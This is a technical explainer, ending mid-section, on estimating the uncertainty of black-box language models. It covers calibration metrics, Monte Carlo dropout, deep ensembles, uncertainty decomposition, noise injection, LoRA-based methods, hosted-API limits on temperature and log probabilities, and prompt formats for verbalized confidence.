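# Estimating the uncertainty of black-box language models without Monte Carlo dropout or deep ensembles

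## Uncertainty, and how dropout and ensembles estimate it

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates numerically how far a user can rely on a prediction. For neural networks, two methods have been the usual baselines since the mid-2010s. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off random units each time. A deep ensemble compares several networks trained from different random starts. Both methods vary the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most people use the strongest ones through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. These users cannot access the weights, so they need estimates based only on outputs.

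Suppose someone asks a language model what year a patent expired and gets a fluent one-sentence answer. To decide whether to act on it, check it elsewhere or ask a specialist, they need to know how likely it is to be right, but the sentence reads the same whether the year is right or wrong. Asking a follow-up question may not help. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was questioned about its confidence in a false answer. The model apologized, then named another book, credited to the wrong author, in an equally assured tone.

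Black-box access means the user can send inputs and read text outputs, but cannot see or change weights, internal activations or token probabilities. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, classifying as white-box any method that reads token probabilities, hidden states or gradients. Some APIs return the log probabilities of output tokens, but a method that depends on them still counts as white-box under this definition.

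### Scores for questions and scores for answers

Suppose a model, asked the patent question over and over, would answer 1998 with probability 0.6, 1997 with probability 0.3 and 1999 with probability 0.1. An uncertainty score describes the spread of that whole distribution, so the question gets a single number. The usual choice is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y),$$

which is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when every answer is equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the three years give 0.898 nats. A confidence score belongs to one particular answer. Here the simplest one is the answer's own probability: 0.6 for 1998 and 0.1 for 1999.

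Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, stress the distinction between uncertainty and confidence, which much of the literature ignores. Their uncertainty score, U(x), depends only on the question x, while their confidence score, C(x, s), also depends on the response s. In their question-answering experiments, confidence predicted more reliably whether a given response was correct. This is expected because an uncertainty score is the same for every answer to a question, whether the answer is 1998 or 1999. The uncertainty score is still the right tool for deciding whether to ask the model a question at all.

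### Ignorance and ambiguity

A model's answers can vary for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or training could reduce it. Ou and colleagues give niche technical subjects and events after the end of training as typical cases for language models. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself. A model that has learned everything about a fair coin will still give heads a probability of one half. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds together, says that no epistemic uncertainty remains once the true distribution of outcomes is known perfectly, even if several outcomes are still possible.

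In language, aleatoric uncertainty comes more often from ambiguity than from chance. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, in 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible answers, because the game took place in February 2018 but belongs to the 2017 season. Asking for the season would remove the ambiguity, whereas further training would not. Textbooks call aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible", but this holds only for a fixed question. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) go further in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, and treat the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modeling convention. The same variation can count as either kind, depending on the class of model and the information it receives.

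The distinction matters to the user because ignorance calls for a reference work or a better model, while ambiguity calls for a clearer question. But most methods for language models estimate only the total uncertainty, and Lin and colleagues argue that this is enough for many practical purposes.

### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination and calibration are separate qualities of a confidence score. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely its probabilities match observed accuracy, so answers given 80% should be right 80% of the time. Discrimination is enough for a user who only wants to send the worst tenth of answers to a reviewer, but a user who weighs the harm of an error against the effort of a check also needs calibration.

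For example, a model might give ten answers, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6. Four of the answers at 0.9 are right, and two of those at 0.6.

AUROC, the standard measure of discrimination, is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer scores higher in 2. AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

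Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers of similar confidence into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the notation of *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where bin B_m holds |B_m| of the n answers, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their mean confidence. The bin at 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The bin at 0.6 has an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Each holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same measure with bins of equal width, and also a stricter one for high-risk uses, the maximum calibration error, which keeps only the worst bin: 0.2 here. Both depend on where the analyst puts the bin edges.

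The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and no bins are needed. A right answer at 0.9 scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81; at 0.6 the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The mean over the ten answers is 0.225.

Changing the scores on the same ten answers shows how the three measures come apart:

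| Confidence scores given to the ten answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one group, 0.6 for the other | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.8 and 0.4, the groups' true accuracies | 0.71 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 for every answer, the overall accuracy | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |

Correcting the probabilities fixes their calibration without changing how the answers are ranked. Assigning every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy also gives a perfect ECE, but the resulting score can't distinguish between answers, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a score is useful. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and failure to distinguish between answers. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the true probability. Lin and colleagues conclude that a score has to rank answers usefully before its overconfidence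 is worth correcting, because a correction can fix the scale afterwards.

### Averaging over plausible weights

A classifier's final step, the softmax, outputs a probability for each class. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warn against reading this probability as the model's confidence. Training determines the network's behavior near the training examples, but far from them the network extrapolates, and the softmax can turn an arbitrary extrapolation into a probability close to 1.

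Bayesian statistics offers a remedy. Many settings of the weights would fit the training data about equally well, and a single trained network is only one of them. Bayesian model averaging lets all of them contribute to the prediction:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Here x is the input, y is a possible output, D is the training data, and w is one complete setting of the weights. The posterior, p(w | D), is how plausible that setting is given the data. When the plausible settings agree on a prediction, their average is as sharp as the individual predictions. Disagreement flattens the average, and this flattening reflects epistemic uncertainty.

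Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so the methods approximate it with a plain mean over a few weight settings. They differ in how they obtain those settings.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout started as a guard against overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit the accidents of its training examples. At each training step the software draws a random 0 or 1 for every unit outside the last layer and silences the units that draw 0. Once training is over, engineers normally turn dropout off and scale the weights to compensate, and the network then gives one fixed output per input. Gal and Ghahramani altered only this last stage:

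1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way. Their theory assumes dropout before every layer of weights.
2. At run time, leave dropout on.
3. Pass the same input through the network T times, drawing a new random set of silent units for each pass.
4. Average the T outputs to get the prediction, and read the uncertainty from their spread.

A network that already has dropout layers needs no retraining for Monte Carlo dropout. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 forward passes to draw smooth graphs, but 10 gave a reasonable estimate. The passes can run in parallel.

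Their main contribution was to justify using the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Dropping a unit is equivalent to setting a column of a weight matrix to zero, so random dropout defines a probability distribution over weights. They showed that ordinary dropout training in effect moves this distribution closer to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. The T passes are therefore samples from an approximate posterior.

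Two of their experiments show what the spread adds to a single prediction. In one, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested them well beyond the last measurement. With dropout off, the network predicted a senseless value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout's prediction was no better, but its standard deviation grew with distance from the data. (With another common type of unit, the spread stayed bounded.) In the other experiment, they gave a digit classifier twelve images of a handwritten 1, each rotated further than the last. The network labeled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For the images labeled 5, the softmax value for that class could be near 1 on a single pass, but over 100 passes the values were scattered across almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

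In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) questioned the Bayesian reading of dropout. A real posterior depends on the data, but practitioners often fix the dropout rate beforehand, and the spread of the predictions depends on that rate. The three researchers found it more natural to see dropout as an average over many thinned networks that share their weights, which raised the question of how networks that share no weights would perform.

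### Deep ensembles

Deep ensembles need no Bayesian argument. The method trains M networks of the same design on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and its own random ordering of the examples. At run time, each network processes the input once, deterministically, and the prediction is the mean of the M sets of probabilities. The recommended M is 5.

Each network in the ensemble is trained almost as usual. The loss, the quantity that training minimizes, has to be a proper scoring rule, and the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use already is one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also added slightly perturbed copies of the training examples, which helped on some datasets, but they treat this step as optional. They advise against training each network on its own random resample of the data, as is standard for ensembles of decision trees. Such a resample contains only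 about 63% of the distinct examples, and resampling made the networks perform worse in their tests. Starting each network from random weights and shuffling the training examples made the networks differ enough.

On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labeled photographs, a single network got 22.2% of the images wrong, five networks together got 19.1% wrong, and ten got 18.7% wrong. The Brier score followed the same pattern, with most of the improvement coming from the first few networks. In a harder test, the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. No digit was the right answer, so a sound method should spread its probability over all ten. Adding networks markedly raised the ensemble's entropy, while Monte Carlo dropout still confidently classified some letters as digits.

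Gillis and Trappenberg report in their survey that independent benchmarks have since confirmed the ranking. The usual explanation, they write, is that networks that start from different random weights end up in different regions of weight space, each a distinct solution to the training problem. Dropout only samples variations on one solution, which tend to share its mistakes on inputs far from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the lead of ensembles narrows once the individual members are well calibrated.

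Monte Carlo dropout needs dropout layers during training and T random forward passes per input. A deep ensemble needs M complete training runs and M ordinary forward passes per input. Both methods require control of the network, which the user of a hosted model does not have.

### Splitting the total into two parts

The members of an ensemble, or the passes of a dropout network, also allow an estimate of how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. Write p_m for the probabilities that member m assigns. Then

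$$H\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Bigr] \;=\; \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m] \;+\; I.$$

The total entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction, equals the mean entropy of the members plus the mutual information I. The mean entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if one knew which member to trust. The mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty. Smith and Gal (2018) computed all three quantities this way from dropout passes in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*.

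The example below shows how this works with two ensemble members and a yes-or-no question. Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of yes and no in percent, and entropies are in nats.

| Member A | Member B | Average | Total entropy | Mean entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
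| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The average prediction is the same whether both members give 50/50 or the two are opposed. Mutual information distinguishes these cases because it measures how much knowing the true answer would reduce uncertainty about the weights. Suppose the answer is yes. If both members gave 50/50, they predicted it equally well, so it gives no new reason to prefer either. Two models that had fully learned a fair coin would behave this way. If the members were opposed, the same answer shifts the odds between them from even to 99 to 1 in favor of member A. One observation would nearly settle which member to prefer, so the training data cannot have settled it already, which is why their disagreement is a sign of ignorance.

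In Smith and Gal's image example, a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 yields high entropy but low mutual information, because every forward pass gives a similar split between the two digits. An input far from the training data should raise both measures.

Mutual information can never exceed total entropy, so it is low whenever the averaged prediction is confident. In the bottom row of the table, both members give "yes" a 99% probability, so all three quantities are low even if the correct answer is "no".

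In practice, different formulas for uncertainty can give similar results. Smith and Gal showed that the variance of the predicted probabilities across passes is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared mutual information with the standard deviation across dropout passes and found that the two measures ranked the test samples in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.98.

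The claim that mutual information measures ignorance is more contentious. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics but dispute this interpretation in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They consider an extreme form of the opposed pair, in which half the belief rests on a certain yes and half on a certain no. Mutual information then takes its highest possible value, 1 bit (0.693 nats). Yet someone with these beliefs is far from ignorant, because they know that chance plays no part in the outcome. A learner who knew nothing would spread belief evenly over every probability of yes from 0 to 1, but the formula gives that learner only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and counts the other 0.72 as aleatoric. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than lack of knowledge.

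Their experiments support this. As the training set grew, the aleatoric estimate should have risen towards a constant, but in three of four cases it started high and fell, which suggests that it included some epistemic uncertainty. When they shrank images to 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed and the epistemic estimate mostly stayed close to zero. The decomposition is still common. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026), for example, computes it in this form from a finite set of members. It is safest to read a high epistemic estimate as a sign that the members disagree, and a low one as only weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty is low.

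The formula also requires at least two members. With a single set of weights, the total entropy equals the mean entropy of the members, so mutual information is always zero, even when epistemic uncertainty is high.

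## Why these methods cannot be run on a hosted model

Users of a hosted model can't run Monte Carlo dropout or deep ensembles on it because they have no access to the network. Downloading a model's weights gives that access, but most large models are trained without dropout, and an ensemble of M models still takes about M times as much compute as one.

| Who wants the estimate | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
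|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | Cannot switch units off | Cannot train members |
| Owner of downloaded weights | Can switch units off, but the model probably never trained that way | Can train small add-ons, rarely whole members |
| Laboratory that trains the model | Would have to add dropout to training, probably at some cost in quality | Can train members, at M times the price |

### Access

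Monte Carlo dropout changes the network in the middle of its computation, and an API request has no field for that. The sampling settings that some APIs offer take effect only at the end, once the network has given every possible next token a score. Temperature, T, is the best known of them:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Here z_i is the network's score for token i, and p_i is the probability of sampling it. Raising the temperature T flattens the probabilities and lowering it sharpens them, but the same weights produce the scores either way. A hundred answers sampled at a high temperature all come from one network, so they give no information about what a separately trained network would have answered.

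The spread of those draws can still reflect ignorance, because a model that has not learned a fact often divides its probability among several candidate answers. But an ambiguous question can also produce spread, and the spread alone can't distinguish the two causes. The ensemble formula can't help an API user distinguish them either, because it needs outputs from several sets of weights and the user has outputs from only one.

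### Large models train without dropout

Dropout guards against overfitting, which is mainly a risk when a network sees the same examples many times. Pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, often passes over its data only once. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes how the usual dropout rate has fallen, from half the units in the first dropout paper in 2012 to a tenth in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, three influential language models from 2018 to 2020. Meta reports no dropout for its more recent LLaMA models.

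To test whether this trend was justified, the three researchers pretrained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two models from the Pythia family, which write text from left to right. They compared training with no dropout, with constant dropout, and with dropout for only the first 35% of training. The models without dropout predicted unseen text better. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and after further training, BERT was better at answering questions about a passage. The advantage was marginal on a test of logical inference. The researchers recommend omitting dropout from single-pass pretraining. The largest model they tested had 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so the evidence for much larger models is indirect. Developers of closed models rarely publish details such as whether they used dropout.

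If a model was trained without dropout, there is no good reason to read the spread of its outputs under dropout as Bayesian uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani's result holds only for networks trained with dropout. Without it, training never fits the smaller networks that dropout creates to the data. Someone who has the weights can still switch units off at run time, and the outputs will vary, but the variation mostly shows how well the network tolerates losing units.

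A model trained without dropout may tolerate the removal of units poorly. Liu, Bauer and Manning found that one of two techniques for editing stored facts worked better on models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. If so, a network trained without dropout has fewer copies left to use when units are removed.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, tried run-time dropout on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Dropping 1% of the outputs in some of the higher layers cut accuracy from 70.11% to 67.50%. Adding small random numbers to the outputs instead gave 70.83%. On 1,221 questions, dropout lost about 32 correct answers and the added noise gained about 9, which is too few to count as an improvement. This is good evidence that dropout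 can harm the answers of a model that never trained with it, although the paper doesn't name the model in this test. The paper also doesn't report how well the dropout passes detected errors, so we don't know whether the spread across them would have been informative.

In a larger study, *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) reach a harsher conclusion, that Monte Carlo dropout is unsuitable for measuring uncertainty in the models that lose accuracy when it is used. The study's design doesn't support this conclusion. They tested 19 transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They trained each one further on 800 true-or-false items and tested it on another 200, with 100 dropout passes per item. At a dropout rate of 0.1, 10 of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off.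 In the worst case, the accuracy of a model specialized in question answering fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, about chance.

However, they scored each pass separately and averaged the accuracies. The usual method averages the probabilities into one prediction, which tends to be more accurate than a typical single pass. They also did not test whether the spread across passes predicted errors, which is the reason for using the method. The models were small, with at most 355 million parameters. On the half of the items meant to test reasoning, average accuracy was 50.8% even with dropout off, so the finding that dropout hardly affects reasoning is weakly supported. The study does show that dropout can badly degrade individual passes in some models, so anyone who plans to use it should first measure the loss on their own task.

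### What an ensemble would cost

Deep ensembles avoid the dropout problem because they need no dropout at all. Their problem is cost, and Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, gives a sense of the scale. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

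$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

This matches the total Meta published. Running the trained model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and storing each parameter in the usual 16-bit format takes two bytes. The table compares one such model with an ensemble of five and with ten dropout passes, the number Gal and Ghahramani found reasonable.

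| | One model | Deep ensemble, M = 5 | Monte Carlo dropout, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Memory for weights | 810 GB | 4,050 GB | 810 GB |
| Operations per token at run time | 8.1 × 10¹¹ | 4.05 × 10¹² | 8.1 × 10¹² |

A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of memory, so a single copy needs two servers and the ensemble needs ten. The members can run in parallel, which keeps the wait short but uses five times the hardware of a single copy. Dropout passes can share one copy of the weights, so they add nothing to the first two rows, although they require more computation than the ensemble at run time.

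The strongest models of 2026 are more expensive to train. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues projected in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At that price, a five-member ensemble would cost over $5 billion. The members could share the preliminary research and the data, but each would need its own final training run and its own post-training, the later stage that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant.

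Ensembles are harder to apply to text generation than to image classification. The members' probabilities are comparable only if they refer to the same text, but members that generate text separately produce different sentences after a few words. One solution is to average their probabilities for the next token, sample one token from the average, and give it to every member before repeating the process. No network can then start the next token until all of them have finished the current one. A faster option is to generate the answer with one member and use the others only to score it, since a network can score all the tokens of a finished text in parallel.

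### What owners of open weights can do

Someone who can download the weights has several cheaper options. None of them works through an ordinary text API.

The simplest needs no training. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replace dropout with small random additions to the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers:

1. Draw a vector of random numbers between 0 and a small limit, such as 0.07.
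2. Add it to the activations in roughly the top third of the layers, and keep it the same for the whole answer.
3. Sample an answer at a temperature of 0.5.
4. Repeat with new vectors until there are ten answers, and compute their entropy.

Using the same noise vector in every chosen layer helps because independent noise can partly cancel out across layers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small Llama model had an AUROC of 0.765 without noise, 0.802 with independent noise and 0.827 with shared noise. Across six models and three datasets, average AUROC rose in every case. The gains ranged from 0.067 on mathematics problems to almost nothing on trivia questions, both with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The researchers noticed no extra delay.

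The researchers present the noise as a sample from an approximate posterior, but they choose its limit by testing which value detects errors best on labeled examples, so the spread does not follow from the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues made a similar objection to fixed dropout rates. The choice of limit also affects how much the method helps. With one setting for all three datasets, scaled to the size of the activations, the Llama model's AUROC on mathematics rose only to 0.799. It is safer to treat noise injection as a useful test of a model's stability than as a measurement of its epistemic uncertainty.

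Other methods start from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller dataset. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The trained correction is called an adapter.

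In *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023), Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph train several adapters on one frozen model and average their predictions. The ensembles improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates over a single adapter. They need little more storage than a single model, but every adapter needs its own forward pass, so running M adapters takes about M times the compute of running one model.

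A Laplace approximation needs only one adapter. After ordinary fine-tuning, it replaces the unknown posterior with a bell-shaped distribution centered on the trained values:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\bigl(\hat\theta,\; (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\bigr).$$

Here θ is the adapter's weights, θ̂ their trained values and D the fine-tuning data. H measures how sharply the loss curves around θ̂, and λ sets how strongly the prior holds the weights near zero. The more steeply the loss rises around θ̂, the narrower the distribution, because fewer weight values fit the data about equally well. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues applied this method to adapters in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) and reported better calibration than with ordinary fine-tuning.

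Bayesian-LoRA estimates uncertainty by learning a distribution over adapter weights during fine-tuning. It reportedly takes about 1.23 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA and uses about 1.003 times as much memory. For someone who already plans to fine-tune, this overhead is small compared with training a second model.

The main limitation of such a posterior is that it leaves out uncertainty about the original weights, which hold most of what the model learned in pretraining. It describes only how well the fine-tuning data determine the adapter when those weights are fixed. Suppose pretraining left a model with the wrong year for the patent, and someone then trains five adapters on customer-service conversations. Nothing in the conversations corrects the mistake, so all five adapters will probably agree on the wrong year. Disagreement among adapters is still a useful warning on the task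 they were trained for, especially when there were few examples, but agreement on a fact from pretraining is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

### Would a larger single model do as well?

All these methods assume that variation in the weights is worth the expense, but a laboratory that can afford to train five models could train one better model instead. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion. By that rule, five times the computation is enough to train a model about 2.2 times as large on about 2.2 times as much text.

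Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a larger network can often replace an ensemble. In their image classification experiments, single larger networks were as accurate as ensembles and estimated uncertainty as well. Disagreement between an ensemble's members added little on unfamiliar images. An ensemble's performance on those images depended mostly on its performance on familiar ones.

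The noise experiments allow a rough test of this idea on language models because they include the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The table gives AUROC for detecting each model's own errors.

| | Mathematics (GSM8K) | CommonsenseQA | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, no noise | 0.716 | 0.706 | 0.740 |
| 7 billion parameters, with noise | 0.761 | 0.716 | 0.751 |
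| 13 billion parameters, no noise | 0.772 | 0.676 | 0.734 |
| 13 billion parameters, with noise | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.751 |

Without noise in the weights, error detection was better for the larger model than for the smaller one on mathematics, but worse on the other two datasets. Adding noise improved the larger model's results on all three, although the confidence intervals overlap on CommonsenseQA. So greater size did not reliably improve error detection or make variation in the weights redundant. The comparison is imperfect because the two models make different mistakes, some of which may be harder to detect. Adding noise to one trained model is also a poor substitute for training several models separately.

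Abe and colleagues make a good case when the goal is better predictions and a better estimate of total uncertainty. However, an API user would have to get that estimate from the larger network's token probabilities, which the provider may not disclose.

### What hosted interfaces still allow

Providers have been removing some of the relevant settings. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states in its September 3 entry that GPT-6 Astra does not support log probabilities, custom temperature values, or custom values of top_p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, mentions none of these settings, so a developer would have to test whether that model supports them.

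Support varied among earlier GPT-5 models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5 nano accepted only a temperature of 1. Another found that the chat version of GPT-5 accepted other temperatures but returned no log probabilities. In a second thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that GPT-5.2 had stopped returning log probabilities, which it had previously returned when reasoning was turned off. Another reply said that the API returned the log probability of each token GPT-5.4 wrote, but an empty list of alternative tokens. These are individual reports, but they show that support can differ between models with similar names and can change while an application is running.

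Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic returns an error for requests with a non-default temperature, top_p or top_k (which limits sampling to a fixed number of tokens), according to *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer's account of the company's migration guide. Google offered log probabilities for some Gemini models in 2025, but it advised leaving the temperature at its default of 1 for Gemini 3. Developers should check which settings and outputs are available for the exact model they plan to use.

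When the temperature is fixed, repeated requests can still give different answers, as long as the provider samples at random. At a temperature of 1 with no other restriction, the answers follow the model's own probabilities. However, the user can't set the temperature to zero for more repeatable output or tune the randomness to get the most informative spread of answers.

Missing log probabilities also matter less for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If x is the question, r a chain of reasoning and a the final answer, then

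$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r).$$

The log probabilities of the answer's tokens give only the probability of the answer after the one chain of reasoning that the model happened to write. Suppose the model's reasoning leads to 1998 in 60% of runs and to another year in the rest. Once a chain has settled on 1998, the model may write that year with a probability of 0.99. This is a poor guide to whether another run would reach the same year, whereas repeated sampling would show that the answer's overall probability is close to 0.6. Log probabilities are much more useful for a short answer without reasoning, because a single request gives the answer's probability directly.

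Hosted fine-tuning used to offer a partial way around the access problem. A developer could train several versions of a model on the provider's servers and compare their answers, much like an ensemble of adapters. OpenAI is now withdrawing fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organizations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. Remaining customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

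One newer product, OpenAI's Decisions API, does return probabilities. It has been generally available since October 22, 2026, and uses the small model GPT-6 Luna to answer questions with a limited set of possible answers. Developers can ask for the probability that a condition is true, a choice from fixed options or a rating against a scale (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). Input costs $0.10 per million tokens, and output is free. In *Release*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes submitting a photograph of two pelicans and asking whether it contained any mammals. The API returned a probability of 0.0.

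The Decisions API is a convenient source of confidence scores for yes-or-no questions, but it does not measure another model's uncertainty. If GPT-6 Astra writes an answer and a developer asks the API whether it is correct, the resulting probability is GPT-6 Luna's estimate, and Luna may lack the knowledge to assess the answer.

The probabilities also need checking before use. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, tested six such products on 100 records of an apartment-leasing assistant, some of which contained errors. OpenAI's product was the best at separating the records with errors from the rest, but Husain and Saha warn against relying on the default threshold of 0.50. In their hypothetical example, a model that scores every record with an error 0.40 and every other record 0.10 ranks them perfectly, but the default threshold would catch none of the errors.

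### What to find out about an interface

Before choosing a method, a developer should send a few test requests to the exact model they plan to use and answer these questions:

- Does the API accept a custom temperature? If not, do repeated requests give different answers?
- Does it return log probabilities? If so, do they cover the alternatives or only the tokens that the model wrote?
- Can the user turn reasoning off? If not, any log probabilities will depend on one chain of reasoning.
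- Is fine-tuning open to new customers, and when will it end?
- If the API returns a probability, which model produced it, and for what event?
- When will the provider retire the model? OpenAI lists a shutdown date for some models in an optional field that software can read automatically.
- Is there an open-weight model that performs well enough on the task? If so, noise injection and adapters become possible.

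## Asking the model how confident it is

Verbalized confidence, a model's written estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, is the cheapest black-box uncertainty estimate. It takes one request, works with any model that writes text, and needs neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature. However, the API doesn't calculate the number. The model generates "90%" token by token, like the rest of its answer, so the number can also be wrong.

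### Prompt formats

The table shows the patent question under six formats, with invented outputs.

| Format | What the prompt asks for | Output | Confidence in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | Best guess and the probability that it is correct | 1998, 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Number in a second call | How likely it is that the patent expired in 1998 | 75% | 0.75 |
| Several candidates | Two best guesses, with a probability for each | 1998: 0.80; 1997: 0.30 | 0.80 |
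| Verbalized probability distribution | All plausible answers plus "none of the above", with probabilities that sum to 1 | 1998: 0.62; 1997: 0.22; 1999: 0.06; none of the above: 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Phrase from a fixed list | Best guess and one phrase from the list | 1998, likely | Depends on the value of "likely" |
| Ordinary hedging | Only the answer | "I believe it expired in 1998, but check the register." | Depends on how someone scores the wording |

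Asking for a confidence score along with the answer adds only a few tokens. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt, which asks for the shortest possible guess and a probability from 0.0 to 1.0, and forbids any other words. Software can read this output easily, but the format leaves no room to work through the question if the model doesn't reason before replying. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a version that asks for the reasoning first, then the answer, then the confidence.

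A second call costs another request, but it can also rate an answer that came from a person or another model.

Asking for several candidates makes the model write down at least one rival answer, but doesn't ensure that the probabilities are consistent. In the table they add up to 1.10, which is impossible for two different expiry years. The verbalized probability distribution avoids this by requiring a sum of 1. On an open question, where the possible answers can't all be listed, the model assigns "none of the above" the probability of everything it left out.

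Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) developed this format in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* and compared it with the simpler ones. The table gives their results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two sets of open questions.

| Format | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | 0.672 | 0.679 | 0.288 | 0.277 |
| Two candidates | 0.648 | 0.705 | 0.240 | 0.186 |
| Verbalized probability distribution | 0.669 | 0.718 | 0.210 | 0.100 |

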